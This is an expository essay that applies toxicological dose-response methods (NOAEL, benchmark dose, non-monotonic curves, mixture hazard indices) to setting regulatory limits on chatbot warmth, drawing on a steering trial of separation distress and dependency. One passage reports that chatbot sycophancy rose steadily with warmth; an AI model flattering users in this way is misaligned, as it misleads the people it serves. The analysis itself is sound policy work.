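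Noise is the closest precedent for chatbots, because the outcome is a feeling that people report. The World Health Organization's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018) used surveys that asked residents how much traffic noise bothered them. It recommended keeping average road noise below 53 decibels, the level at which 10% of people were "highly annoyed". For disturbed sleep, which the World Health Organization considered more serious, the threshold was 3% of people.

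The effect sizes chosen for lead and methylmercury differ more than they appear to, though both were meant to protect children's minds. If test scores follow a bell curve and exposure lowers every child's score equally, a fall of 0.36 standard deviations doubles the share of abnormal scores from 5% to 10%. On an IQ test that would be 5.4 points, so the American agency started from an effect for methylmercury more than five times as large as EFSA's for lead.

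EFSA's strict standard is a shift of one IQ point, or about 0.07 standard deviations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, any difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots was probably smaller than 0.05 standard deviations. So even by EFSA's standard, a month of chatbot warmth changed average mental health too little to justify a limit. The same trial could easily lead to a limit if separation distress were the endpoint.

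### A moral judgement presented as science

If the choice of endpoint decides whether there is a limit at all, critics can say that the decision is really moral and that the statistics only make it look scientific. Even the word "adverse" expresses a value judgement, as Englert and Maynard note in a toxicology textbook, where they define it as "disadvantageous" or "harmful". No experiment can show that it is bad for a widower to miss his chatbot. Two regulators could each publish a number with a confidence interval after choosing different endpoints on moral grounds. One who finds friendship with machines degrading could choose separation distress, while one who thinks that adults may befriend whatever they like could choose depression.

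Toxicologists can reply that they make the same kind of judgement and make it openly. Hardy and colleagues define a biologically relevant effect as one that experts judge important and meaningful for health. They also require assessors to document the evidence they considered and how they weighed it. EFSA published its reason for choosing a 1% rise in blood pressure, so anyone who disagrees can challenge that reason.

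This reply is only partly true, even of toxicology. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts*, a paper on hormone-disrupting chemicals, says that the process for deciding which effects are adverse is not transparent, and questions whether assessors apply the word consistently.

Nobody thinks a child is better off with a lower IQ, so the argument about lead is over how much loss to accept. For chatbots, people also disagree about whether some of the changes are losses, and the comparison with lead obscures this. The widower who is sad on Friday wants his chatbot back, unlike a resident who is annoyed by lorries and wants fewer of them, so the noise guidelines don't resolve the disagreement.

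Regulators could narrow the disagreement by letting users judge which effects are bad for them. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what people want now and what they want on reflection, and give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit. Researchers could ask chatbot users whether they want to cut down, whether they have tried and whether they succeeded. Someone who has tried to cut down and failed has a problem by their own standards, while the contented widower does not. This wouldn't work for young children, or for a user whose chatbot has convinced him that he is a prophet, since he may have no regrets. Other people would have to judge for them.

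Most people could probably agree that failed attempts to cut down, lasting loneliness and harm from wrong medical advice are all bad. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for these endpoints, but none has a dose-response curve for warmth yet. Separation distress has one, but people are much less likely to agree that it is a harm.

They would also have to agree on the size of the effect, preferably before the trial. Hardy and colleagues recommend this partly because the size determines how many participants a study needs. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as EFSA's one IQ point. For a shift as large as the one behind the methylmercury value, about 120 in each would be enough. A chatbot company that had to pay for the trial would therefore have a reason to argue for the larger effect.

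## Calculating a benchmark dose

Once people have agreed which effect to prevent, assessors need a dose to start from. The older starting point is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study detected no adverse effect. Many assessors now prefer the benchmark dose, which they estimate from a curve fitted to the study's data.

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that send 0, 3, 6 or 12 very warm messages a day, where "very warm" means at least as warm as a fixed reference reply. Six months later, they count the people who are persistently lonely.

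| Very warm messages a day | Persistently lonely |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 12 | 30% |

### The highest dose with no detected effect

To find the NOAEL, the researchers test whether each group's difference from the zero group is statistically significant. With 60 people in each group, 30% is significantly higher than 10% but 20% is not, so the NOAEL is six messages a day. With 200 people in each group, 20% is also significantly higher, and the NOAEL falls to three. With 20 people in each group, even the rise from 10% to 30% is not significant, so the NOAEL is twelve, the highest dose in the trial.

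The chatbots do the same harm in all three versions, but the smallest trial produces the highest apparently safe dose. EFSA's current *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) warns of this problem. It reports that the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes and 5% for measurements.

The NOAEL also has to be one of the doses the researchers chose to test. If every tested dose has a significant effect, there is no NOAEL, and assessors may have to start from the lowest tested dose, even though a lower one might also do harm.

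According to the Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), toxicologists do not assume that a NOAEL is a dose without any effect.

### Fitting a curve

A benchmark dose uses the results from all four groups at once. The assessor starts with a formula for the curve. One of the standard formulas for yes-or-no outcomes is

P(d) = a + (1 − a) × (1 − e^(−b × d^k))

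P(d) is the share of people affected at dose d, and a is the share affected at a dose of zero. The number b controls how quickly the risk rises, and k controls the shape of the curve. With k fixed at 1 to keep the example simple, the values of a and b that make the observed results most likely are about 0.098 and 0.0207. The curve then passes within half a percentage point of the observed share in every group.

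The assessor also needs a benchmark response, the size of effect chosen in advance. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually an extra risk of 10%, where

extra risk = [P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)]

The denominator is the share of people who would not be persistently lonely at a dose of zero, so the formula gives the proportion of those people whom the dose harms. On the fitted curve, extra risk equals 1 − e^(−b × d). It reaches 10% at a benchmark dose of 0.105 / 0.0207, or about 5.1 messages a day. Nobody in the trial received this dose. At this dose, about 19% of people would be persistently lonely.

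### Why assessors use the lower bound

Another sample of people would have given a slightly different curve and so a different benchmark dose. Assessors therefore calculate a range for the benchmark dose and normally start from the bottom of that range, the BMDL. They conventionally set the BMDL so that there is a 5% chance that the true benchmark dose is lower.

The table gives approximate values for the invented trial at four sizes, with the same percentages each time.

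| People in each group | NOAEL | Benchmark dose | BMDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 3 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | None | 5.1 | 4.5 |

As the trial gets smaller, the NOAEL rises but the BMDL falls. A company that wants a generous limit therefore benefits from a small trial if the limit is based on the NOAEL, but from a large one if it is based on the BMDL. This is probably the strongest practical argument for using benchmark doses for chatbots, since the companies may well be paying for the trials.

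A very small trial can still produce a useless BMDL. With 20 people in each group, the data barely rule out a flat line, so the top of the range for the benchmark dose is very high. More and colleagues advise assessors to consider an alternative to the BMDL if the top of the range is more than 50 times the bottom, or if the benchmark dose is more than 20 times the BMDL. They admit these cut-offs have no theoretical basis. They also advise against raising the benchmark response afterwards to get a more convenient answer.

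### Averaging several curves

Other formulas would also fit the invented data. One assumes that people's sensitivity to the dose follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It fits about as well as the formula above and gives a benchmark dose of 5.2 messages a day, almost the same as before.

The two formulas give very different limits for very small risks. For an extra risk of one in a million, the first gives a limit of one very warm message every 57 years, and the second gives roughly one every two months. The estimates for chlordane in drinking water differed more than a thousandfold for the same reason. Assessors avoid much of this problem by choosing a benchmark response, such as 10%, within the range observed in the study.

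Even within that range, formulas can give different results when the data are sparse. EFSA handles this with model averaging. The assessor fits eight formulas to yes-or-no data and sixteen versions to measurements, because each formula is then paired with two assumptions about how individual results scatter around the average. All the versions normally start with equal weight, and those that fit the data better gain weight. The assessor then uses these weights to combine their ranges for the benchmark dose.

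When well-fitting formulas give different results, the combined range gets wider and the BMDL usually falls. Averaging also stops an assessor from picking the formula that gives the most convenient number. But it works only if at least one formula fits well. This is a problem for separation distress, which peaked at moderate warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because all of EFSA's formulas either rise throughout or fall throughout.

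### Percentages and standard deviations

Separation distress is a rating from 0 to 100, so it has no share of affected people to put into the formula for extra risk. For measurements like this, assessors can express the effect in two other ways:

relative change = [μ(d) − μ(0)] / μ(0)

change in standard deviations = [μ(d) − μ(0)] / σ(0)

Here μ(d) is the average at dose d, and σ(0) is the standard deviation among people at a dose of zero. EFSA uses relative change. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prefers standard deviations, and usually uses a change of one. This is a large shift because, if the top 1% of unexposed people count as abnormal and the results follow a bell curve, it raises the share of people in the abnormal range from 1% to about 9%. That is fairly close to the 10% extra risk that both agencies use for yes-or-no outcomes.

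The Committee on Toxicity describes EFSA's default for measurements as a 5% change, a figure that dates from 2009. Under the 2022 guidance, which no longer gives a fixed percentage, assessors should first look for an established benchmark response and, if there isn't one, ask experts what size of change would matter biologically. If the experts can't justify a figure, assessors shouldn't base a guidance value on that endpoint. *Use of the BMD Approach in Risk Assessment* (Bottex, 2023), prepared for an EFSA workshop, presents these steps as a flow chart, with a fallback of 10% for yes-or-no data and none for measurements.

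Applied strictly, this rule could exclude separation distress. Sadness about a chatbot has no established benchmark response, and experts disagree about whether it is harmful. Assessors could still calculate doses for several possible benchmark responses to see how much the choice matters. In practice, they may also use a conventional value, as the panel that assessed the arsenic compound did when it chose 10%.

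### Where the agencies disagree

EFSA and the EPA both consider the benchmark dose scientifically better than the NOAEL, but they calculate it differently. The Committee on Toxicity compares their approaches.

| Choice | EFSA | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | Average of several | Single best-fitting one |
| Statistics | Bayesian | Frequentist |
| Benchmark response, yes-or-no outcomes | 10% extra risk | 10% extra risk |
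| Benchmark response, measurements | Relative change, justified case by case | Standard deviations |
| Limits on the curve's shape | Wary of strict ones | Recommends them, to avoid implausibly steep rises at low doses |

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and updates it with the data. A frequentist analysis uses only the data and describes how often its procedure would give a correct answer if researchers repeated the study many times. The two give similar benchmark doses when the Bayesian analysis starts with little information.

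The Bayesian method is attractive for chatbots because assessors could use the result of one trial as the starting point for the next. More and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen starting point can bias the answer. A trial of a 2024 model might well mislead assessors about a companion bot released two years later.

The EPA objects to averaging because it is complex and harder to explain to non-specialists. Its software now offers Bayesian averaging, though the agency has published no technical guidance on using it. A firm that sells the same chatbot in Europe and America could face two different limits based on the same trial.

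The UK committee is more cautious than either agency, and recommends using benchmark doses alongside NOAELs for now. It agrees that benchmark doses are valuable when a study has no NOAEL, and for comparing the potency of different substances. But many older studies used a few large dose groups, which suits significance tests better than curve-fitting. If an effect appears only at the highest dose, there may be too little information to fit a curve, and the NOAEL may be the only option. Different software can also produce different benchmark doses from the same data.

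Committee members were particularly worried about "black box" modelling, in which assessors report a program's output without understanding its assumptions. They described a growing split between toxicologists who accept only benchmark doses and those who distrust the method as subjective. The committee wants case studies that compare the programs, and new studies with more dose levels.

The case for keeping the NOAEL as the main method is weak for chatbots, because there is no existing body of studies to accommodate and researchers can design new trials with enough doses to fit a curve. The warning about black boxes matters more here, because few people who study chatbots have any training in toxicology.

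### The six-point rise in sadness

The illustrative calculations below use published figures from Kirk and colleagues' trial to check whether its effects would reach the usual benchmark responses. They don't give benchmark doses, because that would require fitting curves to the individual answers.

Separation distress was 6.04 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. The averages for separation distress, perceived understanding and reliance ranged from 41.9 to 49.5, so the difference was 12 to 14% of the average for separation distress. That is well above EFSA's old default benchmark response of 5%, which corresponds to a rise of 2.1 to 2.5 points.

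The main paper doesn't give the standard deviation of people's answers, but 30 points is a reasonable assumption for a slider from 0 to 100. The difference would then be 0.2 standard deviations.

The published averages also help to bound the standard deviation. The 44% of people who said goodbye averaged 65.6, and the rest averaged 35.9. Even if everyone within each group had given the same answer, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points. It could be at most 50 on this slider, if half the people were at each end. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was therefore between 0.12 and 0.41 standard deviations, well below one.

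Assuming a standard deviation of 30, the six-point difference compares with possible benchmark responses as follows.

| Benchmark response | Points needed | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 standard deviations, as in EFSA's value for lead | 2 | Yes |
| 5% of the average | 2.1 to 2.5 | Yes |
| 10% of the average | 4.2 to 5.0 | Yes |
| 0.36 standard deviations, as in the EPA's value for methylmercury | 11 | No |
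| One standard deviation | 30 | No |

Relative change also depends on how the researchers number the slider. If the slider had run from 100 to 200, the average would have been about 145 and the same six points would be a 4% rise, below the 5% default. Renumbering the slider doesn't affect a change measured in standard deviations, so the EPA's unit is the better one for questionnaires. However, the standard deviation depends on who takes part. It would be smaller in a trial of people with very similar attitudes to chatbots, so the same six points would be a larger change in the EPA's unit.

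The original data are public, so anyone could calculate the true standard deviation. They would also need to account for each person answering the question on up to four Fridays. Toxicologists have a similar problem with animals from the same litter, whose results tend to be alike. More and colleagues warn that if assessors ignore this similarity, the range for the benchmark dose will be too narrow. The BMDL would then usually be too high.

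### The dependency pattern

Across the whole trial, 23.0% of participants came to like the chatbot less while missing it more. A person either shows this pattern or doesn't, so the formula for extra risk applies.

The current version of Kirk and colleagues' paper gives an odds ratio and a number needed to harm for each comparison. These two figures and the overall rate are enough to calculate the proportions. For warm chatbots compared with cold ones, the odds ratio is 1.28 and the number needed to harm is 23, a difference of 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. Two pairs of proportions match both figures, and the pair that fits the overall rate of 23.0% is about 20.8% with cold chatbots and 25.1% with warm ones. The extra risk is then (1/23) / (1 − 0.208), or 5.5%.

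The same method can compare people who had a warm chatbot and emotional topics with people who had a cold chatbot and political topics. For this comparison, the current version gives a number needed to harm of 11 and an odds ratio of 1.70. The ranges in the table are rough 90% intervals calculated from the published p-values.

| Comparison | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Extra risk | Range |
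|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm against cold | 20.8% | 25.1% | 5.5% | 1 to 10% |
| Warm and emotional against cold and political | 17.8% | 26.8% | 11% | 5 to 17% |

For warmth alone, an earlier version of the paper gave a number needed to harm of 20 and an odds ratio of 1.32, which would make the extra risk about 6.3%. For warmth with emotional talk, it gave 12 and 1.63, which would make the extra risk about 10.2%.

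Only the combination of warmth and emotional talk reaches the 10% benchmark response on the best estimates from either version. Given the ranges, however, the true extra risk from the combination could easily be below 10%, and the extra risk from warmth alone could be 10% or slightly more.

That upper figure matters because assessors start from the BMDL, which is roughly the dose at which the effect could plausibly be as large as the benchmark response. For warmth alone, that dose might be close to the warm settings in the trial, even though the best estimate of the effect at those settings is well below the benchmark response.

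The combined figure is also awkward to turn into a limit on warmth because part of it comes from the topic of conversation. A company can set how warm its chatbot is, but users largely decide whether to talk about a divorce or the housing budget. A regulator could set the limit by assuming a user who talks about emotional topics.

### Where is zero?

Every formula for effect size compares the response at a given dose with the response at zero. The trial's steering multiplier λ ran from −1 to 1, and zero on that scale is whatever manner Meta gave Llama, not an absence of warmth.

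EFSA's formulas can't take negative doses. If d is −1 and k is 0.5, for instance, d^k is the square root of −1. An assessor could set the coldest chatbot's dose to zero and count upwards from there, or set the unsteered chatbot's dose to zero and discard the colder ones.

The choice can decide whether an ordinary product passes. Suppose average separation distress rises in a straight line from 42 at a λ of −1 to 46 at 0 and 50 at 1. This roughly matches the six-point gap between warm and cold chatbots in the trial, though it ignores the peak. A benchmark response of 5% then gives the following results.

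| Chatbot treated as zero | Rise needed | Benchmark dose (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Coldest (λ = −1) | 2.1 points | −0.5 |
| Unsteered (λ = 0) | 2.3 points | 0.6 |

Kirk and colleagues placed the median model of 2025 at a λ of just under 0.3, which would be well above the first benchmark dose and well below the second. A benchmark response of one standard deviation would give no usable dose, because on the same straight line a 30-point rise would need λ to increase by 7.5, and the researchers found the model stable only between about −2 and 2.

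Neither choice of zero is satisfactory. The researchers trained the steering vector to make the cold chatbots impersonal, and few people would want a regulator to treat that as a chatbot's natural state. Using the unsteered model as zero leaves only three doses, and EFSA's formulas need at least four unless the assessor has other information to add.

More and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with nutrients. People need some iron to stay healthy, so a diet without iron can't be the baseline for safety. The guidance suggests measuring changes from the response at an agreed intake, but notes that there are few practical examples. Similarly, a regulator could choose a plain, polite chatbot as the reference and publish its replies. Although the benchmark dose would depend partly on this choice, everyone could see what the reference was.

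The invented trial counted very warm messages because that count has a true zero. But people who receive no very warm messages may be using a cool chatbot or no chatbot, and these two groups may not be equally lonely. A trial of loneliness would need both groups. Comparing warm chatbots with a cool one measures the effect of warmth, while comparing them with no chatbot measures the effect of the whole product. A trial of separation distress can only make the comparison with a cool chatbot, because people without a chatbot can't report how sad they are when their conversations with it end.

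## Curves that rise and then fall

Assessors who fit a benchmark dose curve normally assume that a higher dose has a larger effect. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the dose was a steering multiplier (λ) that measures intensity, attachment peaked at a λ of 0.5 and was weaker at 1, the warmest setting. The third premise requires a curve that researchers can estimate, but a regulator also needs one on which a limit makes sense.

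### Four shapes

| Shape | Harm as the dose rises | Limit it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None at first, then rising | A ceiling below the threshold |
| Linear without a threshold | Rising steadily from zero | A ceiling where the risk becomes unacceptable |
| U-shaped | Falling, then rising | A floor and a ceiling |
| Peaked | Rising, then falling | A ceiling well below the peak |

Threshold and linear curves are monotonic, which means they never change direction. Lowering the dose can't make the effect worse, so a limit that is too low may lose some benefit but does no harm on that endpoint.

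The other two are non-monotonic. More, Benford and colleagues (2021) use this term in *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, written for EFSA, when the slope changes sign within the range of doses tested. On a U-shaped curve, both too little and too much are harmful. On a peaked curve, people at a very high dose may be as safe as people at a low one, and lowering someone's dose can leave them worse off.

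### Many small steps

A threshold can be hard to see in a mixed population. Zarn, Zürcher and Geiser point out in *Toxic Responses Induced at High Doses May Affect Benchmark Doses* that when the outcome is yes-or-no, each animal either responds at a given dose or doesn't. If the animals were clones in identical conditions, none would respond below a certain dose and all would respond above it, so the graph would be a single step. Real animals start responding at different doses, so their separate steps combine into what looks like a slope.

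Suppose that, of ten chatbot users, one becomes distressed at two very warm messages a day, three more users at four messages, another four users at six messages, and the last two users at eight. The share of distressed users rises from 10% to 40%, 80% and then 100%. With thousands of users whose thresholds were spread across this whole range, the graph would be a smooth curve, even though each person has a sharp threshold.

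A smooth curve therefore doesn't establish that a small dose harms everyone slightly. But it gives a regulator no obvious place to set a limit, because there may always be a user with a lower threshold than any found so far. In practice, the regulator would have to decide how many people to leave unprotected, as with a chemical that has no threshold.

### Capping warmth at 0.75 or 0.25

The averages below are invented, but they peak at the same setting as the trial's and have the same six-point gap between warm and cold chatbots.

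| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average separation distress | 42 | 44 | 46 | 51 | 47 |

Suppose a regulator caps λ at 0.75 to reduce distress. The cap still allows 0.5, the worst dose in the table. It could also increase distress, because a firm with a chatbot at 1 would have to make it colder. If distress changes linearly between the listed doses, lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 would raise average distress among the firm's users from 47 to 49.

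A cap at 0.25 rules out the peak. But Kirk and colleagues placed the median model of 2025 at just under 0.3, so this cap would probably forbid more than half of that year's models. Bringing the median model down to 0.25 would lower average distress by less than half a point. The larger benefit would come from stopping firms from raising their models to 0.5, because that increase would add about two points of distress.

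A firm that wants users to miss its chatbot would choose the peak, 0.5. A firm that only wants good ratings would end up near it, because people also liked the chatbot best at that setting. A cap above the peak would therefore mostly forbid chatbots that few firms would want to sell.

A regulator who considered only this endpoint could forbid the settings around 0.5 and allow anything warmer. That would be a bad idea because sycophancy and the belief that AI is actually conscious both kept rising with λ, so both were worst with the warmest chatbot. A limit based on sycophancy would avoid the problem of the peak.

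Some people may also have no peak, and the average would not show this. Before the two studies, Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into enthusiasts (56%) and sceptics (44%) by their attitudes to human-like AI. Suppose the groups are equal in size and respond as follows.

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 50 | 58 | 64 |
| Sceptics | 42 | 44 | 30 |
| Average | 46 | 51 | 47 |

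The averages match the first table, yet the warmest chatbot is the worst for enthusiasts. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for the two groups, but that doesn't show whether both groups' curves turn down. Anyone could use the released data to fit a separate curve for each group. If the enthusiasts' curve keeps rising, a companion firm that sells mainly to them would have a reason to go well past 0.5, and a cap at 0.75 would be useful after all.

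### Is the peak real?

EFSA commissioned a review of apparently non-monotonic curves from Beausoleil and colleagues, who checked each data set with six questions:

- Could chance explain the shape if the chemical had no effect at all?
- Could chance explain it if the true curve only rose or only fell?
- Could a single odd dose group explain it?
- Is the rise or the fall smaller than 5%?
- Is the curve implausibly steep?
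- Does it change direction more than once, or not at all?

Each check was a question, and a data set passed if the answer was no. Of 179 data sets from animal studies, each with at least five dose groups, 10 passed all six checks and 36 passed five. In most cases, a single outlying group probably caused the apparent change in the curve's direction. The reviewers had searched for studies that discussed such curves, so the share of data sets that pass may be even lower across all toxicology studies. But most studies test too few doses to detect a change in direction.

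The peak in attachment would probably fail the third check. Only one tested dose, given to about 400 people, was above 0.5, and without that group the curve would only rise. Several outcomes turned down at that dose, including liking and the desire for future AI companionship, but those answers all came from the same people, so they are not independent evidence. The negative squared and cubed terms in the fitted curves were statistically significant, but a curve that levels off without falling would also bend that way. The curve for goodbyes would fail the last check too, because it also turns upwards at the cold end.

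A peak that fails a check may still be real. For example, More and colleagues accepted peaks in several caffeine studies that had failed the third check, because they knew of a mechanism. Low doses of caffeine make mice and rats more active by blocking a receptor in the brain, while high doses act on other targets and make them less active. Alcohol similarly excites animals at low doses and sedates them at higher ones. The uncanny valley could be such a mechanism for chatbots, but Kirk and colleagues offered it as an analogy and did not test it. A trial with settings of 0.75 and 1.25 as well as 1 would give more convincing evidence.

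EFSA's procedure depends on where the curve turns. If it turns at the high end, assessors proceed as usual, because a smaller effect at a very high dose doesn't change the lowest harmful dose. If it turns at the low end, they have to find out whether the effect is a harm in itself or an early change that might lead to one, and whether other experiments support it.

Tropane alkaloids, plant toxins that can contaminate food, slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones. EFSA based its limit on the highest dose that did not slow the heart, which also protected people from the faster heart rate. A regulator could treat attachment the same way, using the rising part of the curve and ignoring the fall. That leads to a ceiling somewhere below 0.5, even if the peak turns out to be a chance result in one dose group.

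Some critics think EFSA's opinion underrates such curves. The Endocrine Society (2021), which represents hormone researchers, called the draft "an inaccurate assessment". The Food Packaging Forum considered the draft "not useful in its present state" and pointed to work by Ana Soto, who describes non-monotonic responses as common. EFSA considered the comments it received before publishing the final version. There, its committee found no clear sign of a non-monotonic effect for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, but a plausible one for the phthalate DEHP, which affects testosterone levels after birth.

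### When the formula can't fall

None of the formulas in More and colleagues' 2022 guidance on benchmark doses can describe a response that rises and then falls. If an assessor applies one to such data, the fitted curve will run between the top of the peak and the lower response at higher doses.

An option in the software package *bmd* makes this easy to follow. Before drawing the curve, it replaces neighbouring results that break the rising order with their average. In the first table of invented results, 51 and 47 both become 49. With the unsteered chatbot as zero, the benchmark doses change as follows.

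| Curve | 5% rise (2.3 points) | 10% rise (4.6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines through the original averages | λ = 0.23 | λ = 0.46 |
| Straight lines after averaging the last two | λ = 0.38 | Never reached |

The median 2025 model is above the first benchmark dose for a 5% rise but below the second, so whether it passes depends on the choice of curve. The averaged curve also never reaches a 10% rise, although people in the group at 0.5 had one.

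Statisticians have formulas for dose-response curves that change direction. *A Strategy to Model Nonmonotonic Dose-Response Curve and Estimate IC50* examines an HIV drug that, at low concentrations, helped a mutant strain of the virus multiply. The usual S-shaped formula either failed to produce an answer or gave a badly biased one, so the researchers developed a method that also works when the curve changes direction. But a more flexible formula needs more doses to fit reliably, and the chatbot trial had only five.

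Results at high doses can distort a limit even when the curve never falls. Zarn and colleagues invented studies with a control group and three dose groups. The low dose had no effect and the middle dose had a barely significant one. They kept those results fixed and raised the number of animals affected at the highest dose, one at a time, until all were affected. They assumed that the extra cases came from a separate mechanism that operated only at the highest dose. The resulting BMDLs spanned a wide range that overlapped with toxic doses. Similarly, users' reactions to a chatbot that claims to have had a childhood could change the calculated limit for one that only says "I'm sorry".

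One remedy is to leave out the highest dose. More and colleagues' 2022 guidance allows this if a different effect clearly interfered with the measured one. In a study of lasiocarpine, a plant toxin, the rats on the highest dose developed fewer tumours, presumably because they died too early. *The Long Goodbye*, a study of a group of cancer-causing pollutants, describes a looser American practice of dropping the highest doses one by one if the response has already levelled off and the curve fits badly.

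It is debatable whether chatbot assessors could do the same. A user who finds the warmest chatbot fake is still reacting to its warmth, whereas a rat that has died can't develop a tumour. The Committee on Toxicity warns of a related temptation to use only data sets that suit the models and ignore more informative ones that don't. Dropping the setting of 1 would also leave at most four doses, the minimum for EFSA's formulas.

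### When a little is good for you

Some toxicologists think that low doses of many poisons are beneficial, a pattern they call hormesis. On a graph of harm against dose, it gives a U-shaped curve. Its best-known advocate, Edward Calabrese, argues in *Challenging Dose-Response Dogma* that plentiful data support hormesis, that the usual models cause needless fear and expense, and that hormesis will replace them.

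EFSA's committee set hormesis aside because it saw its job as judging the safety of food, not its benefits. The review it commissioned also gives little support for assuming by default that a curve changes direction, since so few of the curves passed every check. A low dose that improves one endpoint may also worsen another. But a chatbot regulator could hardly ignore benefits, because people use warm chatbots for comfort and company.

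Nutrients may be a better comparison for human-like behaviour than poisons. Too little of a vitamin makes people ill, and too much may do so as well. Toxicologists therefore define an acceptable range of oral intake, with deficiency below it and toxicity above it. Deficiency and toxicity involve different biological processes, so assessors can set the minimum from the deficiency curve and the maximum from the toxicity curve.

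The trial offers one hint that a chatbot can be too cold. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative afterwards, a far higher share than at any other setting. If people in that group said goodbye at the average rate, this was roughly 25 to 30 people. The question was about their feelings towards the AI, not their mood or health. Someone who gets a curt reply to a friendly goodbye may well think less of the chatbot without being any worse off.

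The health results are evidence against setting a minimum level of warmth. People with cold chatbots ended the month in the same average emotional health as people with warm ones, whereas a sailor who gets no vitamin C develops scurvy. People with cold chatbots could still call a friend. The mood boost from a warm chatbot also shrank by 0.12 points a session, or more than two points over the month.

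People with nobody to ring might need the warmth more than others do. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that AI companions reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but these reports cover whole products and don't separate out the effect of warmth.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, links intense companionship with chatbots to lower well-being. This may be because unhappy people seek company. If so, a colder chatbot could take away something they depend on. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign lonely people to chatbots of differing warmth and see whether those with the coldest ones did worse.

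If there is a floor, it is probably well below the warmth of current products, since few people reacted badly to saying goodbye even at −0.5. Firms would hardly need a legal minimum, because they have little reason to sell a chatbot that nobody likes. But assessors might need a floor to check their own calculations, because the benchmark dose for a 5% rise, measured from the coldest chatbot, was only about −0.5, and the BMDL would be lower still. The 2022 guidance by More and colleagues describes the same problem with nutrients, where the margin between need and toxicity can be so narrow that the BMDL falls below the amount required for health.

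## When several cues act together

The very warm reply to the rejected job applicant combines three cues: claimed feelings, claimed experiences and attempts to build a bond. If a regulator sets a separate limit for each cue, a chatbot could meet all three limits and still do harm through the combination. The fifth premise is that assessors can combine the effects of several cues, as they already do for chemicals that people take in together.

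### How toxicologists predict a mixture

There are too many mixtures to test, so toxicologists predict their effects from what each chemical does alone. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) explains how EFSA does this and describes two main models.

Dose addition treats the chemicals as if they were dilutions of one another. Suppose four messages a day with claimed feelings distress 10% of users, and ten messages a day with pet names also distress 10%. Two of the first kind plus five of the second should then distress 10% as well, because each is half of an equally effective dose. For two cues, A and B, a mixture has the chosen effect when

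dA/DA + dB/DB = 1

Here dA and dB are the doses in the mixture, and DA and DB are the doses that would have that effect alone.

Independent action, also called response addition, multiplies people's chances of escaping each effect:

P = 1 − (1 − pA) × (1 − pB)

If a chatbot's claims to have feelings distress 10% of users and its pet names distress 20%, then 72% of users (0.9 × 0.8) are distressed by neither and 28% by at least one. This assumes that users sensitive to one cue are no more likely than other users to be sensitive to the second. If everyone upset by claimed feelings is also upset by pet names, the total is 20%. The assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because people who want a companion probably respond to both cues.

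The two models can give opposite predictions for low doses. Suppose the threshold is four messages a day for claimed feelings and ten for pet names, and a user gets three of the first and eight of the second. Independent action predicts no effect, because each dose is below its threshold. Dose addition predicts an effect, because the doses, as fractions of their thresholds, add up to 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55, which is above 1. An experiment by Carvalho and colleagues, cited by More and colleagues, shows why this difference matters. Mixtures of 14 or 19 pollutants harmed algae, water fleas, and fish and frog embryos, even though each pollutant was at the concentration set by its environmental quality standard.

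EFSA assumes dose addition unless there is evidence for another model. Toxicologists call a mixture synergistic if its effect is stronger than the chosen model predicts, and antagonistic if it is weaker. Synergy seems to be uncommon among chemicals. In a review by Cedergreen that More and colleagues describe, it occurred in 7% of 194 pairs of pesticides, 3% of 21 pairs of metals and 26% of 136 pairs of antifouling agents.

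Synergy may be more common when the things combined are very different. *Quantifying synergistic interactions* pooled experiments that exposed animals to a chemical and a parasite together, and in 77% of the combinations more animals died than predicted. That figure counts every excess, however small, so some of it is chance. Human-like cues may also be very different from each other, as with a pet name and a chatbot's memory of last week's conversation. It is also unclear whether dose addition protects people well enough when a mixture has dozens of ingredients, and *Mixture Risk Assessment of Complex Real-Life Mixtures* describes plans to test this with up to 50 chemicals at once.

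### The hazard index

To apply dose addition, regulators can divide each exposure by its own limit and add the results to get a hazard index. According to the Food Packaging Forum, EFSA adopted this calculation in a 2020 report on combined exposures. The following example calculates the index for a heavy user of a hypothetical chatbot.

| Cue | Messages a day | Limit | Fraction of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
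| Claimed feelings | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Pet names | 7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Hazard index | | | 1.1 |

The chatbot complies with both limits, but the index is above 1. In EFSA's system this is a reason to look more closely, because the first calculation uses deliberately simple assumptions. It doesn't mean that anyone has been harmed. The company could lower the index to 1 by cutting either pet names to six a day or claimed feelings to one and a half a day, depending on which its users would miss less.

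The fractions can be added only if the limits protect against the same harm, so a fraction of a limit that prevents distress shouldn't be added to a fraction of one that prevents false beliefs about AI. For this reason EFSA groups pesticides by their specific toxic effects, as *Guidance Document on Scientific criteria for grouping chemicals into assessment groups* explains. Uncertainty factors can also distort the total. If assessors divided one benchmark dose by 100 and the other by 10, 0.7 of the first limit is much further from harm than 0.7 of the second.

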